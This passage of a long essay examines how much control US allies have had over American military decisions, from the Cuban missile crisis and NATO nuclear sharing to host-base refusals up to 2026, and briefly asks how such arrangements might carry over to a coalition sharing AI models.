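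Kennedy had sent Acheson to see de Gaulle eighteen months earlier, on what looked like better terms. At their meeting on 20 April 1961, Acheson explained a review of NATO policy and assured de Gaulle that the president was still considering it. Kennedy approved the policy the next day, which left hardly any time for French views to affect it.

The only protest about consultation at the NATO council was over a rumour. The Belgian ambassador complained after hearing on the radio that General Lauris Norstad, the American commander of NATO forces in Europe, had put those forces on alert without asking the council. His Dutch colleague added that even small powers deserved to be consulted. Both withdrew their remarks after an American general read out Norstad's order, which only urged commanders to be more vigilant. Kent, who was in the room, described the scene in the State Department's *Memorandum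 for the record, November 14*, and mentioned no similar complaint about the blockade. The ambassadors seem to have accepted that Kennedy could risk a war without asking them, but not that he could give orders to their troops.

### Macmillan's telephone calls

Macmillan first responded that the British had lived under the threat of annihilation for years and that Americans would get used to it too. He also wondered whether Kennedy should have sent Khrushchev a private ultimatum, but Kennedy had already settled on a public one. The opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, told American officials that Macmillan was annoyed at being told so late.

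Kennedy kept his promise to stay in touch with Macmillan. They spoke soon after the speech, and the British record of the call is the National Archives' *Kennedy & Macmillan talk about Cuba* (1962). Macmillan asked how Kennedy saw the way out. Macmillan feared a crisis that dragged on, and said that in his experience weakness came from not using enough strength at the start. He did not sound dovish that night, although Risse-Kappen regards the British as the most dovish of the major allies. Later in the week Macmillan advised against invading Cuba and pressed for a deal.

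On 26 October Kennedy told British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan about unofficial reports that the Soviets might withdraw their weapons in return for a guarantee of Cuba's territory, according to the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan*. Macmillan offered to immobilise the 60 American-made Thor missiles in Britain during talks, to help Khrushchev save face. Kennedy said he would consider it. Twigg and Scott (2000) find that the Thors ultimately played no diplomatic role.

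The British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, a friend of the president, may have had more effect. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) that Ormsby-Gore suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev longer to think. The president agreed at once, but historians have questioned whether the navy moved its interception line.

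By the second week, Kennedy was at least consulting Britain. Risse-Kappen concedes that it is unclear whether British proposals changed the outcome. He thinks they strengthened a president who was already looking for a deal. If so, Macmillan played much the same role as he did in the test ban talks. No other allied leader had calls like these, and Danes and Belgians could not have counted on Macmillan to speak for them.

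### Diefenbaker's delay

Canada had a stronger claim to early notice than most allies because it ran a joint air defence command, NORAD, with the United States. Yet Prime Minister Diefenbaker had only two hours' warning. When Kennedy's envoy read him the speech, he objected strongly to the words "dishonest" and "dishonorable", which the draft applied to the Soviet foreign minister. Kennedy used neither word on television, possibly because of Diefenbaker's objection, but the policy did not change.

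That evening Diefenbaker annoyed Kennedy by proposing that independent United Nations inspectors examine the sites in Cuba. He also held off when Washington wanted Canadian forces raised to the equivalent of the American DEFCON 3. Valour Canada's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the delay as a protest by a man determined to prove that Canada should have been consulted. The Diefenbaker Canada Centre suggests that personal dislike of Kennedy may also have contributed. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the cabinet debated for two days and authorised the alert on 24 October, after other NATO members had publicly backed the blockade.

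By then the defence minister, Douglas Harkness, had raised the alert level without Diefenbaker's permission. Diefenbaker had what amounted to a veto over the use of Canadian forces, but Harkness went around him, and the blockade did not depend on those forces. According to Valour Canada, 80% of Canadians opposed Diefenbaker's decision.

### The secret trade over Turkey's missiles

The bargain that ended the crisis involved weapons on allied soil. Turkey hosted fifteen American Jupiter missiles and Italy hosted thirty. Bernstein explains in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Turkey owned its missiles under a 1959 agreement, while the Americans kept the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Moscow Radio broadcast a letter from Khrushchev offering to take his missiles out of Cuba if the United States took the Jupiters out of Turkey. Bundy warned that all of NATO would think Washington was selling out its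 allies to protect itself. Kennedy thought many people, including many in allied countries, would find the offer reasonable.

That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that if the Soviet missiles left Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade the island and would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months". The promise about the Jupiters had to stay secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles. When he then tried to put the missile trade in writing, Robert Kennedy refused.

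Only nine American officials knew of Robert Kennedy's promise to Dobrynin to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, according to the National Security Archive. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them, and Macmillan seems not to have known either. Accounts differ on what the Turks thought beforehand. Risse-Kappen writes that their foreign ministry had hinted to the American and British ambassadors that it might accept a withdrawal later, in a NATO setting. The Archive's editors find that Turkish officials had shown no such inclination. Even such a hint would have been far short of agreement to Kennedy's promise.

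Washington then had to get the Jupiter missiles out without revealing why. It told Italy and Turkey that it wanted to replace an obsolete weapon with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean. This was a good military reason, since the Jupiters were easy to destroy on the ground, but not the only one. When the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked in January 1963 whether there had been a deal with Moscow, Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, both denied it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month and reported that almost everyone he spoke to suspected an agreement.

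Turkey was harder to persuade. Its defence minister worried that Turks would lose confidence in the United States, and asked for Turkish sailors on the submarines. The Americans refused, but offered earlier delivery of fighter-bombers. The Turkish military held out until March, when an American general visited Ankara and promised more military aid. A Polaris submarine called at the port of Izmir in April as a show of commitment, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April, as the National Security Archive (2023) recounts. Almost six months earlier, Robert Kennedy had promised that the missiles would be gone in four or five months.

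The Turks therefore got something for their consent, and their bargaining may have delayed the removal by a few weeks. They might have got much more if they had known how badly Kennedy needed their consent, but Washington hid from them that he had already promised Khrushchev to remove the missiles.

The truth about the deal came out slowly. Rusk and McNamara told Congress there had been no trade, and in December 1962 a magazine story with inside sources established the version in which Khrushchev simply "blinked". İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told his parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of the deal in 1963. The surviving American insiders did not fully acknowledge it until 1989, when Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had altered *Thirteen Days* to conceal it. Pentagon censors still tried to hide it after that. Unredacted's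 *Still "Secret" After All These Years* (2012) describes a chronology of the crisis from which they had cut the word "Turkey", although it came from a letter Khrushchev had broadcast to the world.

### Whether being considered is a kind of control

On one reading, people in Britain, West Germany and Turkey might have died because of decisions their governments had no part in. Kennedy's telegram and the French minutes strongly support this reading for the first week, as do his denials to Fanfani for the period afterwards. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, defended the exclusion, saying that with the British and French governments involved, "we would never have done it".

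Risse-Kappen accepts that Kennedy broke the norm of consulting allies in the first week, but argues that concern for them still shaped his choices. Kennedy told his advisers in the ExComm that a strike on Cuba "may lose Berlin". West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and the Soviets could have seized it in reply. The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union around Cuba and had many more nuclear weapons, so Risse-Kappen thinks the case for restraint makes little sense unless Kennedy counted Europe's safety as part of America's. The failure to consult allies may even have helped supporters of the blockade prevail, because they could argue that bombing Cuba without asking the allies would wreck NATO.

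The French minutes partly support him. Acheson told de Gaulle that Kennedy had dropped the idea of bombing partly because the European allies would have faced a high risk of reprisals. But Acheson had come to win French support, and this was a tactful thing to say. Kennedy gave Macmillan more mixed reasons. He wanted to reduce the chance of losing Berlin or starting a world war, but he also needed days to assemble an invasion force, and he admitted that it would be "very nice" to be able to take Cuba that night. The ExComm recordings are better evidence, because in them Kennedy worried about Berlin with no ally present to impress.

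It is still hard to say how much of this was concern for allies, because American troops were in Berlin and a war that began there could have reached American cities. Concern for the alliance could also support different policies. Officials who favoured an air strike said that trading away the Jupiters would show Europeans that America put itself first. Kennedy made the trade but hid it, misleading two NATO members largely to protect the alliance's unity.

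If Risse-Kappen is right that fear for Europe tipped Kennedy towards the blockade, the allies were safer because he had them in mind, but they did not control what he did. Acheson knew Europe's leaders well and had told Kennedy in 1961 that the United States was too light-hearted about "kicking our friends around", yet he wanted to bomb the missiles. If the president had agreed with him, the allies would have woken to news of an air strike that Macmillan could not have prevented, even though their interests were the same. They depended on Kennedy's judgement and goodwill, a kind of dependence Pettit calls domination. They also depended on his guesses about what they wanted, which they could not correct unless he asked them.

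### Whether secrecy and haste excused it

Kennedy had good reasons to tell few people about the missiles at first, and telling all fourteen other members of NATO would have been reckless. By 22 October the CIA thought that four and perhaps eight of the missiles were ready to launch. If Khrushchev had learned that the Americans knew, he could have announced the missiles himself before Kennedy had a response. An air strike would also have needed surprise.

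These reasons apply much less well to Macmillan. Kennedy spent from Tuesday to Saturday deciding what to do, and British intelligence officers knew about the missiles by Friday without the news reaching Moscow. A private conversation on Thursday would have taken about an hour, and Kennedy would have heard Macmillan's suggestion of a private ultimatum in time to use it. Acheson, though, assumed that the United States "could not really consult" its allies beforehand and could only warn them.

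Late notice also did less harm with a blockade than it would with many other operations. As Acheson told de Gaulle, the allies could still give advice before anyone fired a shot. A cyberattack like the one on the drone factories would be more like the air strike, since it might be over before an ally could reply.

The secrecy about the Jupiters needs a different defence, because the Soviets knew about the trade and the allies did not. On 27 October there was probably no time to negotiate with Turkey. Kennedy feared the fighting might start within days, and a public Turkish refusal could have ruined the deal. By January the danger had passed, but he still misled Fanfani. He may have been right that the truth would damage trust in American promises, but a president could say the same about almost any decision that allies would resent.

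## What control nuclear sharing gives to allies

NATO's nuclear sharing gives the countries that host American bombs far less say over their use than Britain had over American atomic bombs in the 1940s. For more than four years, an American president needed British consent to use one. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to this at Quebec in August 1943, when they merged their countries' bomb projects. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed the two countries never to use the weapon against each other, and to use it against anyone else only if both agreed. This covered every atomic bomb either country might build, wherever it was.

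Britain used its right of approval once, in July 1945, when Churchill gave the parallel consent that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki required from the British prime minister (Gower 2020). In *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Michaels (2022) considers it debatable whether a British objection would have changed the American decision.

The agreement was secret, even from Congress, which in 1946 passed a law cutting off almost all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. Two leading senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, learned of the consent clause in 1947 and insisted that it be dropped. Britain had no bomb yet and badly needed economic aid that Congress had to approve. In January 1948 it gave up the clause and two years of its share of Congolese uranium in return for some technical information. Britain had never had physical control over the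 bombs, so its right to consent lasted only as long as Washington was willing to honour it.

Later British governments recovered part of what they had lost. By 1961 Britain and the United States had an understanding that the prime minister and the president would speak personally and decide jointly before anyone used American nuclear weapons from British bases. Britain could expect, at most, to be consulted about the use of American weapons elsewhere.

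### Keys and locks

The Thor missiles that Britain hosted from the late 1950s had a physical control. The Royal Air Force operated them, but the Americans kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so in theory either government could prevent a nuclear strike with that missile. But in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2025) recalls that a congressman who visited in 1959 found a British officer holding both keys, and that the Pentagon seemed indifferent.

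Custody was even looser at some airfields. In 1960 congressional investigators found West German pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. A single American enlisted man guarded each plane or pair of planes, and he had no workable instructions for what to do if a pilot took off without permission. The investigators worried about a deranged pilot, a coup by colonels, or a West German government that decided to use the weapons on its own.

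Betts uses this episode to separate two kinds of control. Positive control is the ability to make sure a weapon fires when its holder wants it to, and negative control is the ability to prevent it from firing. For a while the West Germans had some positive control over a few American bombs. But they had no negative control over the main American force, and could not have kept a bomber in Nebraska from taking off. An ally that wants a say over American decisions needs negative control.

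President Kennedy paused the deployment of nuclear weapons to allies, and from 1962 the United States fitted the weapons with permissive action links. These electronic locks prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code, which Americans hold. Modern versions take a code of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023).

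The locks addressed the American worry that an ally might use a bomb without permission, but not the allies' worry that the United States might use one without asking them. A lock that also required a code from the host government could address both, but no NATO government has announced one.

Some allies got a written promise of joint control. After Italy bargained hard, the United States agreed in 1962 to use the nuclear weapons stored there only with the Italian government's consent. Only the Jupiter missiles among them had two physical keys, and those left Italy the following year. Canada's opposition leader, Lester Pearson, promised voters in 1963 that a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch. As prime minister, he secured a rule that both governments had to authorise the use of American warheads in Canada. But a 1965 document listed emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on North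 America, in which the commander of the joint air defence command could bypass Canadian approval. Majnemer (2025) describes both agreements in *A Nuclear Veto?* and concludes that they could reassure an ally only if it trusted the United States.

Britain could have asked for two keys again in the early 1980s, when American cruise missiles were due to arrive. Margaret Thatcher's government decided against it, partly because asking would have implied that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans. Officials took some comfort from the fact that crews were supposed to drive the missiles to firing areas outside the base, which would need British cooperation, although the crews could technically launch them from inside.

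### The fleet that NATO never built

The most ambitious attempt at joint control was the Multilateral Force, which NATO governments debated in the early 1960s. Under the main version, the allies would jointly own a fleet of surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews of mixed nationality. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for about eighteen months to test the idea.

The members could not agree on who would give the order to fire. If every member had a veto, the fleet might never fire, and the Soviet Union would know it. If a majority could decide, the United States might find itself in a nuclear war it had voted against. The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five governments should decide by majority in wartime, which would have let three countries without nuclear weapons outvote the United States and Britain. NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, proposed weighted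 votes, and Washington rejected that too. It wanted to keep its own veto, but a fleet subject to an American veto could not reassure Europeans who feared that the Americans would refuse to fire.

The fleet also would have done nothing for Europeans who feared that the United States would use nuclear weapons too readily, because a vote over its 200 missiles would have left the president free to use all the others. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1961 that joint controls could guarantee neither that the NATO force would respond to an attack nor that American bombers would hold back. MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project tries to avoid this problem by banning members from training frontier models outside it. By contrast, no government in the 1960s proposed that the United States give up its separate nuclear arsenal.

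By the mid-1960s the allies had abandoned the fleet. In December 1966 they set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss nuclear policy. Every NATO member except France now belongs to it.

### How a bomb would be released today

The United States keeps about 100 B61 bombs in Europe. The detailed procedure for using one is secret, but official statements and historical documents give the outline. Suppose Russian troops have broken through in Lithuania, and NATO's military commander wants a Belgian aircraft to drop a bomb stored at Kleine Brogel, in eastern Belgium.

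A request to use nuclear weapons would probably start with a commander near the front and go up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American general or admiral and also commands US forces in Europe. He could stop the request by declining to pass it on, but the president could still order a nuclear strike through the American chain of command.

At Athens in May 1962, NATO ministers agreed guidelines for consulting each other about using nuclear weapons. After a Soviet nuclear attack, there would be very little chance to consult. After a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult, and after a smaller one they would consult before any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States also promised that year to consult on using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world if time permitted. Simon Lunn (2018), in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear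 Posture*, gives the general formula as "time and circumstance permitting", and the American president would presumably judge whether they did.

In 1968 NATO said it would give "special weight" to the views of a country that hosts the nuclear weapon or provides the aircraft to deliver it. Belgium would qualify on both counts. The phrase gave Belgium no formal veto, and nobody has explained how much weight it means.

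The Nuclear Planning Group would then have to give the mission its explicit political approval, according to a 2022 NATO factsheet that Majnemer quotes. Since the group decides by consensus, any of its 31 members could in principle block a NATO mission. This requirement is a stronger commitment than Washington was willing to make during the Cold War, when the group's job was peacetime planning. In 2018 Lunn still described consultation as widely expected but not required.

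The factsheet also calls for authorisation from "the US President and UK Prime Minister". Read literally, this would give Britain a veto over the use of an American bomb on a Belgian aircraft. Lunn's account suggests that each leader authorises only the use of their own country's weapons.

If the president authorised the strike, American personnel at Kleine Brogel would receive the unlocking code. Their squadron, which looks after the bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, would hand one over to the Belgian air force. NATO says the United States keeps "absolute" control and custody of the bombs until that handover.

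Finally, the Belgian government would have to let its pilot take off. It could order its air force to stand down even after the president had approved the strike and the Americans had unlocked the bomb. Mattelaer's *Nuclear Sharing and NATO as a 'Nuclear Alliance'* calls this a dual key, because the mission needs both the bomb and the aircraft. But Belgium can withhold only its own aircraft and crew, and the president has plenty of other aircraft.

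| Step | Who can stop it | How a determined president could get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Request | NATO's commander in Europe | Order a strike through the American chain of command |
| Consultation | Nobody | No need |
| Political approval | Any member of the Nuclear Planning Group | Act outside NATO |
| Authorisation | The US president | Does not arise |
| Unlocking | The United States | Does not arise |
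| Take-off | The host government | Use American aircraft or a different weapon |

Denmark, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic are among the allies that provide non-nuclear support for NATO's nuclear missions, such as refuelling aircraft in the air or attacking enemy air defences. They could withhold this support if the United States launched a nuclear strike that NATO had not approved. Majnemer thinks the United States could provide the support itself, and that allies without bombs on their soil have few practical means of stopping such a strike.

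### A veto over one aircraft

A Belgian refusal to provide aircraft would affect very little of the American arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Kleine Brogel air base held 10 to 15 bombs, well under 1% of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the US military stockpile. A president who wanted a small nuclear explosion could instead use a low-yield warhead on a submarine missile, which needs no host country.

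Even a host's power over the bombs on its soil varies. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft would deliver the bombs stored at four bases, which held 40 to 60 in all. American aircraft would deliver the other 40 to 60, stored at Aviano in Italy and Incirlik in Turkey. Italy could ground its own pilots at Ghedi, but at Aviano the United States has both the bombs and the planes. Turkey does not allow American combat aircraft to stay permanently at Incirlik, so they would have to fly in to collect the bombs. Turkey could try to close its airspace to them, so the United States might find Turkey harder to bypass than Italy, even though no Turkish pilot would be involved.

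Any host could also block a runway or surround a base with its own troops. It is unclear whether a government would do this to its main protector during a war, and the United States might already have flown the bombs out.

An ally's refusal to take part can still matter when the weapon has no use elsewhere. In 1978 President Carter dropped plans to produce the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage, after European leaders could not guarantee that they would accept it. The bomb was meant mainly to stop Soviet tanks in Europe, so there was little reason to build it without European hosts. As with the attack on the drone factories, a refusal works only when the ally's contribution is irreplaceable, and a Belgian fighter-bomber can be replaced.

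### Why allies did not all want a veto

Many allies had mixed feelings about gaining more control over the use of nuclear weapons. A threat to use the weapons deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and each additional government that can veto their use makes the threat less believable. West German officials wanted to be consulted before anyone used nuclear weapons on German soil, but they also recognised that giving several governments a veto would weaken deterrence. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government were wary of taking any part in decisions about nuclear use because, if voters knew that Denmark could influence the decisions, ministers would face strong pressure to oppose it.

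Majnemer thinks this tension could return. In a recent survey, most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Poland and the Baltic states, which are closer to Russia, may care more about whether the nuclear threat is believable than about who can block a launch. She also argues that President Trump has given allies reason to doubt that the United States would keep its agreements to consult them, and that a formal veto is therefore worth less than it used to be.

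Vagueness about how much control allies had suited almost everyone during the Cold War. Governments could tell their voters that they had a say and tell the Soviet Union that NATO would act quickly. Some of this vagueness remains. In May 2026, NATO said on its website that allies keep political control of nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances", and also that the United States has absolute control of the bombs. Both claims can be true only if political control means agreeing on policy and approving missions, without any physical means of stopping the Americans.

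### What the allies gained

The Nuclear Planning Group gave allied ministers and officials regular access to plans that the United States had previously kept largely to itself, and let them help write the rules for using nuclear weapons. In 1969 NATO adopted guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The guidelines grew out of a paper by the British and West German defence ministers, Denis Healey and Gerhard Schröder, and set out what ministers should consider when deciding whether to use the weapons. In 1983, at Montebello in Canada, the group decided to withdraw 1,400 American warheads from Europe. In both cases allies influenced American plans or deployments in peacetime, when there was time to argue.

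Mattelaer adds that host countries can have a greater say by sharing the risks, and that their air forces gain nuclear expertise. A Belgian officer who has trained for the mission can ask better questions about it than one who has only read an American briefing.

The Nuclear Planning Group's later record is less impressive. Lunn found that NATO ambassadors had apparently not held a formal meeting of the group for 15 years, although a staff group met weekly. A separate High Level Group of senior officials from national capitals did much of the work. The United States chairs it, and its meetings are largely at the chair's discretion. Most allies were passive. An official told Lunn that newer members tended to behave as "concerned spectators" who wanted information and reassurance. The allies were partly responsible for this record, because nuclear weapons were unpopular with their voters and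 many governments preferred not to draw attention to them.

Betts concludes that nuclear sharing since the 1960s has been a symbolic compromise, because it neither lets an ally use the weapons if Washington refuses nor stops Washington from escalating against the ally's wishes. He grants that symbols matter politically and that the system has operational uses. The public evidence supports him on the decision to fire, but he gives too little credit to the 1969 guidelines. The options that planners prepare in peacetime limit what a president can easily choose in a crisis, and the allies had more influence over those options than they would have over the final order.

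### Britain's return and the talks of 2026

Britain rejoined this system in 2025. On 25 June the government told parliament that it would buy 12 American F-35A jets and join NATO's air-delivered nuclear mission (Hansard, *Nuclear-certified Aircraft Procurement*, 2025). That September, a minister said that the bombs would stay under American control and custody. The mission would go ahead only if the Nuclear Planning Group authorised it, and the prime minister would always decide whether Britain took part (Ministry of Defence, *F-35 Aircraft*, 2025). The rule was much the same in 1980, when the defence secretary told the Commons that both governments had to authorise American nuclear weapons on British Nimrod aircraft (Hansard, 1980).

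Britain also has its own nuclear missiles on submarines, which the prime minister can launch without American permission. The new aircraft will add a nuclear option that the prime minister cannot use alone, so Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) calls it far from a sovereign capability. Britain can keep the 12 jets on the ground, but this veto covers only an option that buying them created. Britain may gain more from a larger part in planning the mission.

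American bombs have probably returned to Britain as well. The United States removed the last of them from RAF Lakenheath, in Suffolk, in about 2007, but The Aviationist's *Discussions Ongoing to Expand US Nuclear Presence in Europe* (2026) reported that the base almost certainly held some again by June 2026. That would make Britain the sixth host.

That month the Financial Times reported that Washington was open to talks about letting more countries host aircraft for the mission, though one person familiar with the talks said an agreement was not imminent. The arms control specialist William Alberque (2026), in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, doubts that many new countries will store bombs. A host needs one agreement with the United States on nuclear cooperation for defence, which goes to Congress, and another on storing and guarding the weapons. He thinks allies that have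 bought F-35As are more likely to have them certified to carry American bombs stored elsewhere. By his figures, this could raise the number of allied F-35As available for the mission from 213 to nearly 600, including 52 from Norway and 43 from Denmark.

Danish and Norwegian ministers would then gain a right of refusal over their own aircraft. But each refusal would matter less, because the commander would have hundreds of other planes to choose from. A larger pool of willing allies also makes NATO's threat more believable.

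### Where the comparison with AI fails

A coalition of democracies could copy some of this by setting up an AI planning group, briefing its members regularly and writing guidelines for military use. The keys and locks would be much harder to copy, because they work on a physical object that has to get from a vault to a target. The Americans can count their bombs at Kleine Brogel, and the Belgians would notice if one left on a Belgian plane. But a model's weights are a file, so Norway could lock every copy in its own data centres and still not know how many others were running in Texas. The coalition's American member would also not need a Norwegian pilot to carry out a cyberattack on the drone factories.

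Governments also use AI far more often than nuclear weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so NATO could reasonably plan to hold a meeting before each use. Lunn also reported that the aircraft for the mission would need at least 30 days to become ready. An intelligence agency might put thousands of questions to a model in an hour, and no council could discuss them one by one. The allies would have to agree in advance on kinds of use, as they did in the guidelines of 1969, and reserve joint decisions for a short list of operations, such as destructive attacks on another state.

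They would also have to decide what counts as use. Dropping a bomb is plainly different from storing one, but the line is less clear with an AI model. An analyst might ask a model for a summary of a factory's computer network, then a list of its weaknesses, then a plan of attack. An ally with a veto over "attacks" would want to know which of these requests its veto first applied to, and the agreement would need to specify this before anyone started work.

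Allies would also find it harder to detect a broken promise to consult them about AI than one about nuclear weapons. If an American president used a nuclear weapon without consulting NATO, every ally would know within hours, and the political damage would be enormous. This gives presidents some reason to keep even a vague promise to consult. A cyberattack, however, can look like an equipment failure, and even its victims may not learn who was responsible or whether an AI model planned it. To tell whether the United States was keeping its word, allies would need access to records of how it used its models.

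## Whether hosting American forces gives a veto

Only a few allies host American nuclear bombs, but dozens of countries host American aircraft, ships, fuel depots or radio stations. The United States sometimes wants to use these sites in a war the host would rather stay out of. Since 1973 several hosts have refused, and the United States has nearly always found another way to go ahead.

### What a host can refuse

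American bombers returned to English airfields in 1948, and British ministers soon worried that the United States might start an atomic war from them. Attlee's government reached an understanding with Truman in 1951, which Churchill and Truman published in January 1952. It made using the bases in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" and said this would be decided "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". British governments have since applied the understanding to conventional raids as well. The Washington Times (2026) describes the rule as allowing only operations that the two governments have agreed in advance. But the 1952 formula is a sentence in a communiqué, and it does not specify how much the Americans must reveal about their targets.

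Australia has a policy of "full knowledge and concurrence" for the sites it shares with the United States. The most important is Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, which controls American satellites that intercept signals and receives warnings of missile launches. In 2013 the defence minister, Stephen Smith, told parliament that full knowledge meant a detailed understanding of every capability and activity on Australian soil. He said concurrence meant approving the presence of a capability, but did not extend to "every activity or tasking undertaken".

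Britain can therefore refuse one bombing raid and accept the next, while Australia accepts or refuses a whole function of a satellite station. The Australian policy gives Australia less power over a single operation, but it may give it more knowledge of what the Americans are doing. Australians work throughout Pine Gap, including as deputy chief, whereas the British formula doesn't place anyone from Britain with the Americans who choose a bomber's targets. It would also be impractical for Australia to approve every task at a station that intercepts signals all day.

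Many other agreements separate routine use from combat. Spain's 1988 agreement lets American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for purposes the two countries or NATO share, but requires Spanish permission for anything else. Turkey's constitution requires a parliamentary vote before foreign troops can deploy there.

Under a 1960 exchange of notes, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there. It has never formally done so. Japanese governments have accepted that the rule does not apply to ships and aircraft that receive their combat orders after leaving Japan. *Do the Benefits Outweigh the Risks of Hosting U.S. Military Bases?* (Teraoka, Klingner and colleagues, 2026) reported that Tokyo was worried about how little Washington had consulted allies before attacking Iran.

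### The airlift and the alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and a week later the United States began flying weapons to Israel in transport planes that needed to refuel on the way. Most European allies refused to help or made it clear that they would refuse if asked, largely because they feared an Arab oil embargo. West Germany quietly tolerated shipments from American depots on its soil, then objected publicly after news broke that Israeli ships were loading weapons at Bremerhaven.

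That left Portugal, which had an air base at Lajes in the Azores. Its prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, hoped to get American weapons for his colonial wars in Africa in return for its use. President Nixon sent him a blunt letter instead, and Caetano gave in. Over the next month the Americans delivered about 22,000 tons of supplies. Without Lajes, the smaller of their two types of transport plane could not have reached Israel with a useful load. Caetano therefore came closer to holding a veto than any other host in this history. He ran a dictatorship and had no free parliament to persuade. The Arab oil producers then put Portugal under embargo.

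Later that month, on the night of 24 October, Nixon's advisers feared that Soviet troops were about to enter the war and raised the alert level of American forces around the world. A US naval radio station at North West Cape in Western Australia, built to send orders to submerged submarines, helped to pass on the alert. Nobody had asked Australia, and its prime minister, Gough Whitlam, found out afterwards. The 1963 agreement on the station gave Australia a right to be consulted about it but no control over the messages.

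Whitlam was angry, and in January 1974 the United States agreed to run the station jointly, with an Australian deputy commander and more Australian staff. The change made the Australian government more likely to know what the station was doing. But it would hardly have helped Whitlam stop the alert, because an order takes minutes to transmit and the Americans had other transmitters.

### The raid on Libya and Turkey's vote

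In April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed American soldiers. President Reagan blamed Libya and asked Margaret Thatcher for permission to attack it with F-111 bombers based in England. She asked about the targets and the legal grounds, then agreed to strikes in self-defence on targets linked to terrorism. She consulted only a few ministers, and parliament heard about the raid afterwards. Polls showed that most British people disapproved.

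France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory, so the crews flew around them through the Strait of Gibraltar, which added more than 2,000 miles to the round trip. Aircraft from two American carriers attacked other Libyan targets the same night, so a British refusal would probably have made the raid smaller without preventing it. Thatcher's questions may have influenced the choice of targets, and she could ask them because Reagan needed her answer.

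In 2003, the United States wanted to send up to 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north, and had offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March, Abdullah Gül's government put the request to parliament, where 264 members voted for it, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The motion failed by three votes because it needed a majority of the 533 members present, which was 267.

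The invasion began less than three weeks later. An American division whose equipment had been waiting on ships off the Turkish coast went to Kuwait instead and reached Iraq after most of the fighting was over. Turkey's refusal kept the Americans from opening a northern front with a ground invasion from its territory, which is more than most allied objections have achieved. Parliament did agree on 20 March to open Turkish airspace.

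### The attack on Iran

Washington can also avoid a veto by not asking to use an ally's base. In June 2025 the British government said it would have to approve any bombing of Iran from Diego Garcia, its island base in the Indian Ocean. A few days later American bombers flew from Missouri to strike Iranian nuclear sites. Britain heard about the raid in advance but received no request to use the island, according to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*.

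In February 2026 President Trump did ask to use Diego Garcia and RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire, for a much larger attack on Iran. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, refused, reportedly because he doubted that the attack was legal. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February, and Trump complained that American planes had to fly many extra hours.

Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states, and one strike in Bahrain narrowly missed British personnel. On 1 March, Starmer allowed the United States to use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers (*PM statement on Iran*, 2026). The government's legal summary narrowed this to missile sites that Iran was using against countries outside the original conflict. *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line*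 (Chatham House, 2026) points out that a pilot flying from Fairford could then attack a launcher aimed at Qatar but not one aimed at American troops. It doubts that anyone could sort Iranian launchers this way during a war.

Ministers also loosened the limits over time. On 20 March they extended the permitted targets to missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Al Arabiya English's *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases* (2026) reported that Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the policy when fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire.

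It is unclear how Britain would have known if the Americans had broken its conditions. Eighteen American bombers arrived at Fairford in March, according to *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by Drone Wars UK, which campaigned against the attacks. They flew under a purely American chain of command, and some crews may have received their targets only after take-off, as crews from Fairford did in 2003. In coalition operations, an allied officer sometimes holds a "red card" to keep their own country's aircraft out of an attack, but Drone Wars UK thinks it unlikely that a British officer could have stopped an American plane. The Ministry of Defence would not tell journalists whether it approved target lists beforehand or checked afterwards what the bombers had hit.

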